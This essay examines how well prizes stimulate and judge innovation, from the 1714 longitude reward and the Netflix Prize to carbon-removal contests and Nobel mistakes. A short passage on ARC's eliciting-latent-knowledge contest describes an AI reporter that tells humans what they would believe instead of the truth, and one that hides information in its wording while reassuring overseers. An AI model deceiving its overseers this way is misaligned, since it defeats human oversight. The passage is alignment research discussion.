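| August 1762 | £1,500 | Award after the Jamaica voyage |
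| August 1763 to February 1765 | £1,315 | £1,000 award after the Barbados voyage; £315 in expenses |
| October 1765 | £7,500 | Rest of the first £10,000 |
| June 1773 | £8,750 | Rest of the second £10,000 |
| Total | £23,065 | |

A separate account drawn up for the House of Commons supports the early entries. It lists several payments to Harrison between 30 June 1737 and 18 September 1764, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Navy Office accounts of monies issued for the development of longitude instruments*. *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017) also treats the Board as both paying for progress and offering a prize.

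Khan's figure of 47 years fits the period from 1726, when Harrison says he began adapting his clocks for the sea, to the final settlement in 1773. Saying that the money came from a source other than the Board is partly defensible. The 1714 Act gave the commissioners no funds, so the Treasurer of the Navy paid Harrison on their orders, partly with money from selling old naval stores. The last £8,750 came from an Act of Parliament that the Board had resisted. The commissioners never certified anyone as the winner of the full reward.

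Harrison did receive the full £20,000, contrary to popular belief. The Board subtracted £2,500 of trial awards from the first £10,000, and Parliament subtracted £1,250 of early grants from the second, leaving £8,750. He had already been paid both of the subtracted amounts, and the other £3,065 he received was on top of the £20,000.

### Were the added demands fair?

Siegel (2009), in *Law and Longitude*, considers how a court might have ruled, and concludes that the Board interpreted the Act reasonably and was not improperly biased. The strongest reason to agree is that Parliament wanted the method for the navy, and a navy with hundreds of ships gains little from one excellent watch that only a man in his seventies can make. Viscount Barrington, who sat on the Board as Treasurer of the Navy, wrote in notes for a speech that the commissioners would have certified the full reward if they had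 been sure others could make equally good timekeepers. Works in Progress adds that in 1714, to "discover" the longitude also meant to disclose how to find it.

According to Cambridge Digital Library's *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779*, the Board worked openly with Harrison for more than two decades before they fell out, so it had not been hostile to clocks from the start.

Harrison's best argument is that he first heard of the extra conditions after the watch had passed its trial. Before the Barbados voyage, he says, his son asked the Board to put in writing that a successful trial would earn the reward without further trouble. Lord Sandwich, who was presiding, replied that this would be a tautology, since nobody could then take the reward from him. Harrison also asks why the Act specified a trial if the commissioners could always order another.

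Harrison also had reason to complain about the judge. Maskelyne was promoting the rival method, and he controlled the clock he compared the watch against during the observatory test. Harrison accused him of having a financial interest in the lunar tables. That charge is doubtful because, according to a note in Barrington's papers, members of the Board could not receive rewards for their own discoveries. But Maskelyne could still have been attached to the lunar method without being paid for it. Works in Progress defends him, arguing that he wanted more data and knew from experience that it worked. The method did work, but in 1765 it took about four hours of calculation, and Harrison pointed out that the moon is too close to the sun to use for about six days a month.

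Neither side's evidence is impartial. Harrison was arguing his own case, and many of the Board's minutes were based on Maskelyne's notes or summaries.

The demand for copies seems to me a fair reading of the Act's purpose, but announcing it after the trial seems unfair. The Board made it worse by leaving the number of copies and the test undefined for so long. Parliament could have avoided most of the quarrel by promising at the outset one sum for a successful voyage and another for a watch that other people could make, which is roughly what it did fifty years later in the 1765 Act.

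The design proved reproducible. Larcum Kendall, one of the watchmakers who had seen H4 taken apart, finished a copy in 1769. James Cook took it on his second Pacific voyage and called it "our never failing friend". But the copy cost £450, and Harrison had expected watches to cost £100 within a few years, so the Board had been right to worry about price. Costs fell sharply only towards the end of the century, after John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw had simplified the design and started producing chronometers in quantity.

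So Parliament eventually got what it wanted, but it is less clear that the £20,000 prize was responsible. Khan notes that Spain, Venice and Holland had all offered large sums and got nothing. Works in Progress credits the Board's smaller grants, saying Harrison could not have gone on working for decades without them. Burton and Nicholas argue that both mattered, with the prize attracting key inventors and the progress payments supporting their research. An earlier version of their paper, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (Nicholas, 2015), found that the timing of those payments had no systematic influence on entry or patents. The payments could still have been essential to Harrison, who said in 1746 that the work left him unable to earn a living any other way and who needed another 13 years to finish H4.

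### Predicting film ratings

Netflix had a much easier target to check. In 2006 the company, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' ratings of films 10 percent more accurately than its own. It published about 100 million past ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, and kept others secret for the test. The measure was the root mean squared error:

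$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{r}_i - r_i)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rating a customer gave, $\hat{r}_i$ is the program's prediction and $n$ is the number of ratings. Squaring makes one error of two stars count as much as four errors of one star. Netflix's own program scored 0.9525, so contestants had to reach 0.8572.

Netflix also made the test hard to game. Teams could submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores, but those scores came from only half of the secret ratings. Netflix used the other half to choose the winner. Contestants never saw their scores on that half, so they could not tune their programs to it by trial and error.

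About 27,000 entrants signed up, according to Khan. In 2009 the winning team scored 0.8567, an improvement of just over 10 percent. A second team matched that score to four decimal places but got nothing because it submitted about twenty minutes later.

Netflix did not use the full winning program. Khan quotes two Netflix engineers who wrote in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. The winners had blended hundreds of models, and Netflix would have had to run each one for millions of customers. The business had also changed. With DVDs, customers waited days for a film, and a star rating was the main sign of whether they had liked it. Once customers were streaming films, Netflix could see which ones they started, finished or gave up on, and predicting ratings mattered less.

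Netflix got more value from a smaller award, a $50,000 progress prize that went in 2007 to a team that had improved on the company's program by about 8 percent. Netflix put two of the team's methods into service, so it got most of the useful accuracy in the first year, for a twentieth of the grand prize. The last 2 percent took two more years and earned the winners $1 million, but was of little use to the business. Even when a contest's measure is sound, a sponsor that sets a fixed target has to guess beforehand where further improvement will stop being useful.

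The contest also brought valuable publicity and gave researchers valuable data. But computer scientists showed that they could identify some customers from the supposedly anonymous ratings. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from a US regulator.

### A test for bacterial infections

The innovation foundation Nesta ran a new Longitude Prize in Britain to mark the 300th anniversary of the longitude reward. In 2014 the public voted to devote it to antibiotic resistance. Bacteria evolve resistance faster when doctors prescribe antibiotics that patients don't need, and doctors often do this because a laboratory takes days to identify an infection. The prize offered £8 million from a £10 million fund for a test that could show that a patient didn't need antibiotics or help choose an effective one. The test had to be accurate, fast, affordable and easy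 to use almost anywhere in the world.

Nesta hoped to find a winner within about five years. The judges awarded the prize in June 2024 to Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company, for a urinary tract infection test. A nurse puts a small urine sample into a cartridge with tiny channels that trap any bacteria, and a machine photographs the bacteria as they are exposed to different antibiotics. The test detects an infection in about 15 minutes and, within about 45 minutes, shows which antibiotics stop the bacteria growing.

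The rules of this prize defined usefulness much more fully than the 1714 Act did. They covered price and ease of use from the beginning, so a contestant could not be surprised by those demands after building a device. But the wait was long, because an entry had to satisfy every condition at once.

The new test is still far from achieving the prize's purpose of slowing antibiotic resistance. It covers one type of infection, but doctors also prescribe many unnecessary antibiotics for coughs and sore throats. It also slows resistance only if clinics buy it and doctors change what they prescribe. In 2023 NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, asked for more research on rapid urine tests before the service adopted them. The prize did not require evidence that the test reduced prescriptions or resistance, and gathering that evidence would probably have taken many more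 years. A payment tied to use, like the one for pneumococcal vaccine, would at least have made the company's income depend on clinics buying the test.

It is also hard to say how much the £8 million added. Khan notes that the US government was offering up to $20 million for a similar test at about the same time. The company would presumably have wanted to sell a fast urine test anyway.

### Removing carbon for longer than the contest

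XPRIZE Carbon Removal required that carbon stay out of the atmosphere for at least a century, but the contest lasted four years, so nobody could observe whether entrants had met that target before the prize money was due. Elon Musk's foundation paid for the contest, which opened in 2021 with $100 million for ways of taking carbon dioxide out of the air or the oceans. Finalists had to remove at least 1,000 tonnes in a year, estimate what it would cost to remove a million tonnes a year and give a credible plan for reaching billions.

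More than 1,300 teams entered. Mati Carbon won the $50 million grand prize in April 2025 for spreading crushed basalt on small farms, mostly in India. Carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater reacts with the rock to form bicarbonate, which rivers carry to the sea, where it can remain for thousands of years. NetZero won $15 million for turning crop waste into a stable charcoal, Vaulted Deep won $8 million for pumping organic waste deep underground, and UNDO won $5 million for another method of spreading rock.

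The judges could check how much material each team had processed, but they had to rely on chemistry and geology to assess whether the carbon would stay stored for a hundred years. The strength of that evidence depends on the method. Vaulted Deep can weigh the waste it buries, and waste under a thick layer of rock is unlikely to escape. It is harder to know how much of the waste's carbon would have reached the air if the company had left it alone. With crushed rock, soil samples can show how much has dissolved, but they vary widely even within one field. Some of the carbon dioxide can also return to the air on its way to the sea, and nobody measures that loss. A figure of 1,000 tonnes therefore combines measurements with a model, and a team may gain more by choosing a model that gives higher estimates than by spreading more rock.

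Independent verification helps with this, because a verifier can reject an optimistic assumption or demand more samples, but it can't supply the missing observation. The sponsor could have held back part of the prize and paid it over the following decades as monitoring continued, but small companies need the money early, and a new company may not exist in thirty years.

Works in Progress argued in 2022 that general carbon prizes were a mistake and sponsors should set narrow benchmarks for particular industries. Narrow benchmarks would have made entries easier to compare. But a sponsor choosing one method in 2021 might well have chosen machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, because they were attracting most of the attention. None of the four main winners used these machines.

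### Contests that depend on opinion

Some sponsors cannot define a target that they could check with a machine or a sea voyage. In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in California, offered prizes for ideas about a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge.

ARC's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted picture would look normal, but the system's internal calculations might represent the theft, since the system has to predict the thief's actions. ARC wanted a way to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from those calculations. People can train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. But a reporter that says whatever a human watching the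 camera would believe also gets those cases right, and it gives the wrong answer when the camera fools people.

Contestants submitted written proposals, and ARC's researchers judged them by looking for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the training would still produce the wrong reporter. A proposal could win without solving the problem if it overcame the counterexamples ARC had already published, even when the judges could think of a new one. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal. It received 197 proposals in about six weeks and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

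One group of winning proposals would reward the reporter for answers that help another AI system, because a truthful answer about the diamond should help more than a merely believable one. The objection is that the reporter could encode the useful information in its choice of words and still tell humans that the diamond is safe.

This way of judging is quick and needs no experiment, and anyone can examine the counterexample that ruled out a proposal. It is biased, though, because the same few people defined the problem, decided what counted as a counterexample and chose the winners, much as the astronomers did on the Board of Longitude. A proposal could lose because of a situation that would never arise in practice, or win because the judges had not thought hard enough. None of the winners solved the problem, and ARC's own research soon moved towards finding formal explanations of a model's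 behaviour. ARC did learn which ideas people would try first and met some capable researchers, which may be what $274,000 can reasonably buy.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which opened in June 2022, judged entries by both measurement and reviewers' opinions. Language models usually get better at a task as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The organisers, a group of academic and independent AI researchers, wanted tasks on which larger models do worse, because these might warn of faults that would grow in future systems. Each entry was a set of test questions, which the organisers ran on models of different sizes from several families. Reviewers then assessed how strong and general the decline was, and whether the task was new, important and well constructed.

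The contest offered $250,000 in prizes, including a grand prize of $100,000. Out of just under a hundred entries, the reviewers chose eleven for third prizes of $5,000 each. They gave no first or second prizes because no entry met their standard of importance for those prizes, so most of the money went unspent. Sponsors rarely withhold prizes this way. Doing so made the third prizes more informative, since the reviewers had evidently not awarded them just to fill places.

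In one winning task, hindsight neglect, the model is given a description of a bet and must answer whether taking it was a good decision. The examples given to the model are all good bets that won or bad bets that lost. The test questions include good bets that lost, and larger models were more likely to base their answers to those on the outcome instead of the odds.

Within months, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google ran all eleven tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. Performance still declined steadily on only four tasks. On six, it fell as models grew and then rose again at the largest size. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered almost every hindsight neglect question correctly.

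The organisers correctly measured the decline in the models they tested. But they wanted to know about models that did not exist yet, and the slope of the curve in 2022 was a poor predictor of their performance.

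## Do prizes produce more invention, and whom do they favour?

The longitude reward and the Netflix contest both ended with a winning entry, but a winner does not show that the prize caused the invention. Williams gives the example of the Archon X Prize, which offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes in ten days at less than $10,000 each. Several companies were already investing in faster sequencing when the sponsors announced the prize. Sponsors tend to choose technologies that look useful, which attract investors for the same reason. The X Prize Foundation cancelled the contest in 2013 because companies were sequencing genomes quickly and cheaply without it. If a team had won a year earlier, people would probably have considered the prize a success.

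Counting how many prizes find a winner doesn't help much either, because people forget prizes that nobody wins. Williams cites a list of about 200 prizes, compiled by the consultancy McKinsey, of which all but a handful had been awarded. But the Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754 to encourage useful inventions, paid out only about a third of the nearly 6,000 premiums it offered up to 1782, according to Khan's *Prestige and Profit* (2017).

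An evaluator needs to compare the technology that has a prize with technologies that don't but would otherwise have developed in much the same way. For genome sequencing, Williams suggests technologies that had similar trends in research investment before the prize was announced. Suppose patents on sequencing rise from 50 to 80 a year after the prize, and patents on the similar technologies rise from 50 to 70. The evaluator can then credit the prize with ten extra patents a year, not thirty. Even ten may be too many, because the sponsor may have chosen sequencing after hearing that a breakthrough was near.

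Choosing prize targets at random would solve this, but few sponsors would do it. Williams describes a randomised experiment in which more than 500 programmers spent ten days on a problem from NASA. It tested whether letting people choose between competing and working in teams improved their work, not whether a prize produces inventions that would not otherwise exist.

### Farm machinery on a timetable

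The Royal Agricultural Society of England unintentionally ran something close to a suitable experiment. It held a show almost every year from 1839 and announced a year ahead which kinds of machine could win prizes. By the mid-1850s it had more entries than its engineers could test, so in 1855 it adopted a three-year rotation, which ran from 1856 to 1872. Machines for tillage and drainage were eligible in one year, those for cultivating and harvesting crops in the next, and those for preparing crops and cattle feed in the third.

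Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, used this timetable to separate the effect of prizes from the society's judgement about which machines were promising. Inventors' progress on ploughs is unlikely to have followed a three-year cycle that a committee had fixed in advance. They matched 15,032 competition entries with British patents and estimated a model of this form:

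$$\mathbb{E}[\text{patents}_{j,t}] = \exp\left(\gamma_1\,\text{money}_{j,t-1} + \gamma_2\,\text{medals}_{j,t-1} + c_j + \tau_t + \text{trends}_j\right)$$

Here $j$ is a category of machine and $t$ is the year of the show. The society announced the prizes in year $t-1$. Prize money enters as a logarithm. The term $c_j$ allows for lasting differences between categories, such as engines attracting more patents than ploughs every year, and $\tau_t$ allows for anything that affected all categories in one year. With both terms included, the model measures whether a category had unusually many patents when it was eligible for unusually large prizes. Brunt and colleagues used the same model for competition entries, and for patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force past the third year, which they took as a sign of quality.

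These are the estimates for the rotation years, with each kind of prize considered separately:

| Change in prizes announced | Entries | Patents | Renewed patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total prize money doubles | +12% | +1% | +1%, not significant |
| One more medal of any kind | No effect | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +144% | +16% | +23% |

The gold medal seems to have had by far the largest effect, but the society often offered one in categories where it was also offering more money. When Brunt and colleagues included both the medal and the money in the model, the medal's effect fell to about 11 percent for entries and 15 percent for renewed patents, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect on all patents was more robust, at 12 percent. These figures also rest on little data. The patent estimates use 159 observations, and the society announced only 16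 gold medals in the century for which prize schedules survive.

Prizes outside the rotation had no detectable effect on patents. This is odd because the society was free to choose fashionable categories for them, which should have made them look more effective than they were. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation worked better because it gave inventors more notice.

More notice also let inventors delay patenting, though. Suppose inventors produce three new ploughs a year. If they all hold back their patents until ploughs become eligible in the third year, the yearly count goes 0, 0, 9 instead of 3, 3, 3, and the prize appears to have increased invention when it only changed the patent dates. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that inventors may have patented more of their existing ideas because they were about to show them to competitors.

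One of their tests makes the first explanation less likely. They repeated the analysis using only inventors who never entered the competitions, and found that a gold medal was still associated with 36 percent more renewed patents. These inventors had less reason to time their patents for the contest, though they may still have been selling machines at the show, since most of the machines on display were not competing. Brunt and colleagues think inventors in general learned from the prizes where farmers wanted improvement.

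Brunt and colleagues also checked whether prizes merely drew inventors away from other machines. Of the 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation, 95 changed category, but entrants were no more likely to switch when the new category offered a prize. In 2011 they concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase in invention. A later version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), allows that redirected effort explains part of the increase.

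### Why a medal could be worth more than cash

The cash prizes were small, averaging about a third of the price of one of the winning machines, and in 1848 the manufacturers agreed that even winners did not recover their expenses. For a given average value, doubling the number of cash prizes went with 23 percent more entries over the whole century, while raising their value did not attract more. So the contests show that a respected medal can do more than a token sum, but not how a medal compares with a sum large enough to pay for the research.

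A medal was valuable as advertising, but only if buyers trusted the judges. The society's engineers measured the force needed to pull each plough and ran reaping machines through real harvests. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that tied cut corn into sheaves, but it awarded nothing after testing the entries in a field. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick, whose machine had failed, won the next year with an improved one.

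This kind of judging was expensive. An estimate from 1878 put the cost of the trials at £2,000 a year. All the cash prizes the society awarded at 91 shows totalled about £13,300 in 1871 prices, less than £150 a show. The society was mostly paying for evaluation, and the expense was a major reason it later held fewer contests.

### Who won the awards?

Khan's several other collections of historical prizes give a much less favourable picture. Her British sample covers more than 400 inventors whom biographical dictionaries credit with important inventions before the Second World War. She reports that fewer than 40 percent of them received any prize or official honour. An education at Oxford, Cambridge or another elite institution doubled the chance of an award, although those universities had little interest in practical subjects at the time. Training or employment in science and technology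 made no significant difference to that chance.

She gives the miners' safety lamp as an example. Around 1815 two men separately designed lamps that would not ignite the gas in coal mines. Sir Humphry Davy, the best-known chemist in Britain, received £2,000. George Stephenson, a colliery engineer with no formal education, received 100 guineas (£105). Stephenson's supporters in the north-east thought this unjust and raised another £1,000 for him, so the people who knew his work best valued it much more than the original donors had.

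Khan linked about 20,000 entries from nineteenth-century industrial fairs in several US cities to patent and census records. In 1860 the exhibitors owned almost twice as much personal property as patent holders in general, and the richer exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals. This looks like the Matthew effect, the tendency of credit and money to go to those who already have them. But Khan notes that wealth may also reflect something she could not observe, such as owning a business. A successful manufacturer might have won by bringing a better machine.

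She also found that her data explained almost none of the variation in who won, and concludes that the awards were fairly random. That doesn't quite follow, because the judges could see how well a machine worked, which a census return doesn't record. *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System* (Khan, 2014) provides stronger evidence, showing that awards were also unrelated to an invention's commercial success. Even so, a judge could reasonably reward a clever machine that later sold badly.

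Khan read several thousand pages of committee reports from France's Society for the Encouragement of National Industry, founded in 1801. The committees gave awards for good workmanship, for imitating foreign goods and even for an applicant's moral character. She is puzzled that sugar received 9.3 percent of the money up to 1851 and locomotives only 1.2 percent. This split seems less damning than the grounds for the awards, because war with Britain had cut France off from cane sugar in the society's early years and there were hardly any locomotives to improve before the 1820s.

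The Royal Society of Arts invited "the ingenious of both sexes" to apply for its premiums, and women received over 10 percent of them, more than one might expect for the period. After accounting for the type of work, however, women were less likely than men to receive cash or gold medals and more likely to receive silver medals.

### Why the societies lost faith in prizes

The Royal Society of Arts barred patented inventions from its prizes and required winners to give up any claim to a patent, so inventors with something valuable had good reason to stay away. John Morris, a carpenter, turned down twenty guineas from the society for his window shutters and took out a patent instead. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the terms of an offer attract mainly the people the sponsor least wants. In Khan's sample of about 2,500 awards, fewer than 15 percent were for patentable inventions.

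The members' tastes made this worse. Annual membership cost two guineas, far too much for most artisans, and landowners and aristocrats had a lot of influence. Between 1754 and 1782, during the early Industrial Revolution, more than half the money went to the "polite arts", such as painting and sculpture, and only 16 percent to manufacturing and mechanics. In 1795 the society was still offering premiums for spinning wheels, decades after the invention of spinning machines. Sir Henry Trueman Wood, its secretary for many years, later called such efforts "quite futile". He thought no committee could have foreseen how industry would develop.

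Khan also finds that medals went to fields that attracted fewer patents in the following decades, which she takes as further evidence of adverse selection. But her sample consists of awards, so she seems to be comparing medals with cash prizes, and we can't tell from this what would have happened in those fields without any prize.

The society faced bankruptcy at the start of the nineteenth century and began to change. It eventually dropped its ban on patented inventions and campaigned for better patent laws. The society and its French counterpart moved towards technical education, and research grants largely replaced inducement prizes in both countries.

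The agricultural society avoided the worst of these mistakes by letting inventors both patent a machine and win a prize for it, and by testing the machines in use. The entries reflect this difference. Few of the famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution appear in the Royal Society of Arts' records, but Brunt and colleagues found 63 percent of the inventions on a standard list of important farm machinery among the agricultural society's entries. Newcomers also did well enough that established manufacturers complained in 1855 that the prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition". Khan's criticism therefore applies most strongly to prizes that exclude patented inventions and are judged by amateurs.

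### Prizes as publicity

Two other historical studies are more favourable to prizes, even ones that carried no money. In *Prizes, Publicity, and Patents*, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2013) studied the Great Exhibition of 1851, an international display of inventions at London's Crystal Palace. They found that later US patenting increased by roughly 40 percent in the technologies that won prizes, compared with other technologies on display. They attribute the increase to publicity, since other inventors could see from the prizes which fields were promising.

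Nicholas found something similar in Japan, where organisers had awarded 1.2 million prizes, most without money, at 8,503 competitions by 1911. Williams puts the increase in patents at about 30 percent.

Khan finds the publicity explanation plausible but wants the effect of publicity separated from that of other sources inventors could learn from, such as patent documents and experience at work. In her own American evidence, however, invention in neighbouring counties increased after patents but not after prizes at industrial fairs. She suggests that prizes may have mattered more in Japan because its patent office did little to spread technical information. If so, prizes are most useful as publicity where people would otherwise not hear about good work, whereas nineteenth-century American inventors could already read about patents in the newspapers.

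### What happens after a recognition prize?

Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, found that prizes were followed by large increases in research on the winning topics, even though modern science already has plenty of journals and conferences to publicise work. They examined over 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines and matched each topic whose researchers had won a prize with others that had been growing in a similar way beforehand. Five to ten years after the prize, the winning topics had produced 40 percent more papers than the matched ones, received 33 percent more citations and attracted 37 percent more newcomers. Research funding did not account for the difference. Growth was greater when the prize came with money or honoured recent work.

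Matching topics on past publication counts addresses the objection that committees pick topics that are already rising, but it can't control for what committee members know beyond those counts. Suppose two topics have each grown from 100 to 150 papers a year, and the members have heard that a new instrument will soon make one of them much easier to study. If they give that topic the prize and it then doubles in size, the prize will appear to have caused growth that would have happened anyway. The larger effect for recent work is equally consistent with this explanation and with a real effect of the prize.

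Growth in a topic isn't necessarily a gain for science. The newcomers would otherwise have worked on something else, and nobody knows whether those projects were worth less. Brunt and colleagues could look for inventors who had switched from one type of machine to another, but if a prize draws scientists from dozens of small topics into one large one, each small topic might shrink too little for anyone to notice.

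The best evidence on how prizes affect the winners themselves comes from mathematics. Every four years, the Fields Medal goes to between two and four mathematicians aged 40 or under. In *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared the medallists with mathematicians of similar standing who had won other major prizes but not this one. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, but afterwards the medallists published less.

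About half of the decline came from medallists moving into unfamiliar subjects, where a paper takes longer to write. David Mumford, for example, won in 1974 for work in algebraic geometry and later turned to computer vision. Such a move counts as a loss if one only counts papers, but a funder may want exactly that from a proven mathematician who no longer needs to impress anyone. Borjas and Doran also measured only what happened after the award. If the hope of a medal makes hundreds of mathematicians work harder in their thirties, that effort could easily outweigh a few missing papers from the winners. Comparing winners with contenders would not reveal this effect, because both groups had hoped to win.

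## How well do Nobel committees judge finished work?

Alfred Nobel left most of his fortune in his 1895 will to fund annual prizes in physics, chemistry, physiology or medicine, literature and peace, which were first awarded in 1901. Sweden's central bank later added a prize in economics, first awarded in 1969. A Nobel committee should have an easier job than someone reading a grant application, because the work is finished and other scientists have often had decades to check it. If expert committees still make serious mistakes, they will presumably make more when they judge work earlier.

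### A year of work in secret

Nobody can apply for a Nobel Prize. Each September the physics committee sends nomination forms to around 3,000 people, according to Physics World. The recipients include past physics laureates, members of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, and professors in the Nordic countries and at selected universities elsewhere. *Nomination and selection of physics laureates* gives the rest of the calendar. Nominations close on 31 January, and outside experts assess the preliminary candidates from March to May. The committee writes a report over the summer, and the Academy's physicists discuss it at two meetings in September. The whole Academy decides by majority vote in early October, and its decision cannot be appealed.

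The physics committee nominally has five voting members. According to *The nomination and decision process*, published by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the academy's committees meet for about ten full days a year and members can serve for at most nine years. Chemistry follows the same procedure. In medicine, an assembly of 50 professors at Stockholm's Karolinska Institute takes the final vote.

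The statutes of the Nobel Foundation keep nominations and evaluations secret for at least 50 years, which lets experts be frank about famous colleagues. The statutes also forbid the prize-givers to record any disagreement over the final decision, so historians can't use the minutes to check whether split votes led to more mistakes. Access isn't automatic even after 50 years. Dolton and Tol (2026), in *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026*, say that nobody has yet released the records of the first eight economics prizes, and that their own request for access got no reply.

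### What happened to "the preceding year"?

Nobel's will gives the money to those who "during the preceding year" had conferred the greatest benefit on humankind. The statutes loosened this before anyone had won a prize, allowing older work to win if its significance became apparent only recently. According to *Excellence in dental research*, the medicine committee's secretary applied this rule in 1939, in a 23-page report on May and Edward Mellanby's research into diet and disease. Some of the studies dated from 1918, but he argued that their practical relevance had become clear only in the previous few years.

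The rule had to be loose because a committee also wants to know that a discovery is true. The Scientist's *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes* notes that recency and "acceptance through corroboration" tend to clash. Corroboration has won. In the three sciences, the average time from publishing the work to receiving the prize has roughly doubled since the 1950s:

| Prize | Winners in 1951–1960 | Winners in 2010–2019 |
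|---|---|---|
| Physics | 12 years | 28 years |
| Chemistry | 16 years | 30 years |
| Medicine | 13 years | 29 years |

In economics, the average wait between the work and the prize has been 30 to 34 years in every decade, and up to 2019 nobody had won within ten years of the work. These figures depend on which publication one counts as the prize-winning work. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, from 2023, reports an average wait of 26 years for medicine over the previous decade.

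Yian Yin, a computational social scientist quoted by Scientific American, suggests that the wait for a prize may have grown because there are now more breakthroughs each year than prizes. That backlog could account for the whole increase, even if the committees have become no more careful. Suppose a field produces four prizeworthy discoveries for every three it can honour, and the committee always takes the oldest. The wait then grows by three months a year, or 15 years over six decades, which is about the increase in the table. The longer wait would still give errors more time to come to light, but nobody would have lengthened it for that purpose.

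Santo Fortunato, who has also studied the delay, thinks major discoveries have become rarer but still win quickly. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won the chemistry prize in 2020, eight years after developing the gene-editing method CRISPR–Cas9.

How long a laureate waited for a Nobel prize depends on where one starts counting. Francis Halzen won the 2026 physics prize for IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole that detects neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Detecting even a few takes an enormous volume of transparent material. *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026) recounts that in the early 1960s the Russian physicist Moisey Markov suggested using natural bodies of water or ice. Halzen and John Learned sketched a detector in the Antarctic ice in 1988, and IceCube detected high-energy neutrinos from beyond the solar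 system in 2013. Halzen therefore waited 38 years from the proposal but only 13 from the result, before which the committee had only a plan to reward.

The medicine prize involved a different sort of delay. Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel won it for optogenetics, a way of switching nerve cells on and off with light (who else deserved a share is disputed, but that is a question of attribution). *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* (Shoba, 2026) describes how Hegemann and Nagel's team put genes from a light-seeking alga into frog eggs and measured an electric current when they shone light on them. They published the first light-sensitive protein in 2002. In 2003 they published a second one, which lets through the ions that make nerve cells fire, and showed that it worked in human cells in a dish. The basic finding could therefore be checked 23 years before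 the prize, but nobody could check in 2003 how much neuroscientists would learn with the method.

Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai shared the chemistry prize for reactions that produce more of some molecules than others. In 1995, Soai published the reaction that now bears his name, and Kagan's work is older.

### Two prizes for mistakes

In 1907 the Danish pathologist Johannes Fibiger found stomach tumours in wild rats that also carried parasitic worms. By 1913 he was reporting that he could give healthy rats stomach cancer by infecting them with the worms. He received the medicine prize for 1926, and the *Award ceremony speech* called his research "immortal".

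He was wrong. Experiments published between 1935 and 1952 showed that the growths were not cancers and that the main cause was a lack of vitamin A in the rats' food.

The committee hesitated before giving Fibiger the prize. In 1926 it asked two experts to assess him together with Katsusaburo Yamagiwa, who had produced cancer in rabbits by painting coal tar on their ears. Folke Henschen recommended that the two men share the prize, but Hilding Bergstrand opposed both, and the committee postponed the award. A year later a third assessor also favoured Fibiger, who won alone.

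There had been one public warning, in 1918, when two researchers, Bullock and Rohdenburg, argued that Fibiger's tumours looked like harmless growths. Fibiger rejected this in print. Bergstrand had a different objection. He thought the experiments merely confirmed what doctors already knew from cancers among chimney sweeps and factory workers, and he doubted that they would do much to explain cancer. That objection applied at least as strongly to Yamagiwa's tar method, which was sound and which cancer researchers went on to use. The surviving assessments are mostly about whether the discovery was important, but the assessors should first have asked whether it was true.

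Nobody could have caught the whole error in 1926, because researchers understood the role of vitamin A only after Fibiger's death in 1928. But another pathologist could have examined the tumours he misidentified, and two had already questioned his identification. Fourteen years had passed since his main experiments, but a delay exposes mistakes only if someone repeats the work in that time.

The other notorious case is the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz. In 1935 he introduced an operation, later known as lobotomy, that cut connections between the front of the brain and the rest. He won half the 1949 medicine prize for its "therapeutic value" in certain psychoses. Lichtman (2022) explains in *Controversies in Selecting Nobel Laureates* that the operation was appealing because Moniz reported good results in severe mental illness when there were no drugs for it. But it could damage patients'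 personalities or leave them in a vegetative state. Doctors later considered it dangerous and unethical, and campaigners tried unsuccessfully to have the prize withdrawn.

Surgeons had been operating for more than a decade, so the committee can't have thought the idea was untested. According to *The mystery of angiography and the "unawarded" Nobel Prize*, many physicians around the world took up the procedure immediately. One of them, the American Walter Freeman, nominated Moniz in 1944. But such popularity is poor evidence that an operation helps patients, because people who have performed it many times are not neutral about whether it works. Moniz argued that the benefits outweighed the harms, but checking that required knowing how similar patients fared without surgery.

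Fibiger had himself shown how to test whether a treatment works. In 1898 he gave a diphtheria serum to some of 484 hospital patients and compared them with the others, in what some historians regard as the first controlled clinical trial. That trial has held up far better than the research on worms that won him the prize. Moniz had also developed a method of making the brain's blood vessels visible on X-rays, which has proved more durable than his surgery. At least one of his 1949 nominators cited both, but the prize was for the surgery alone.

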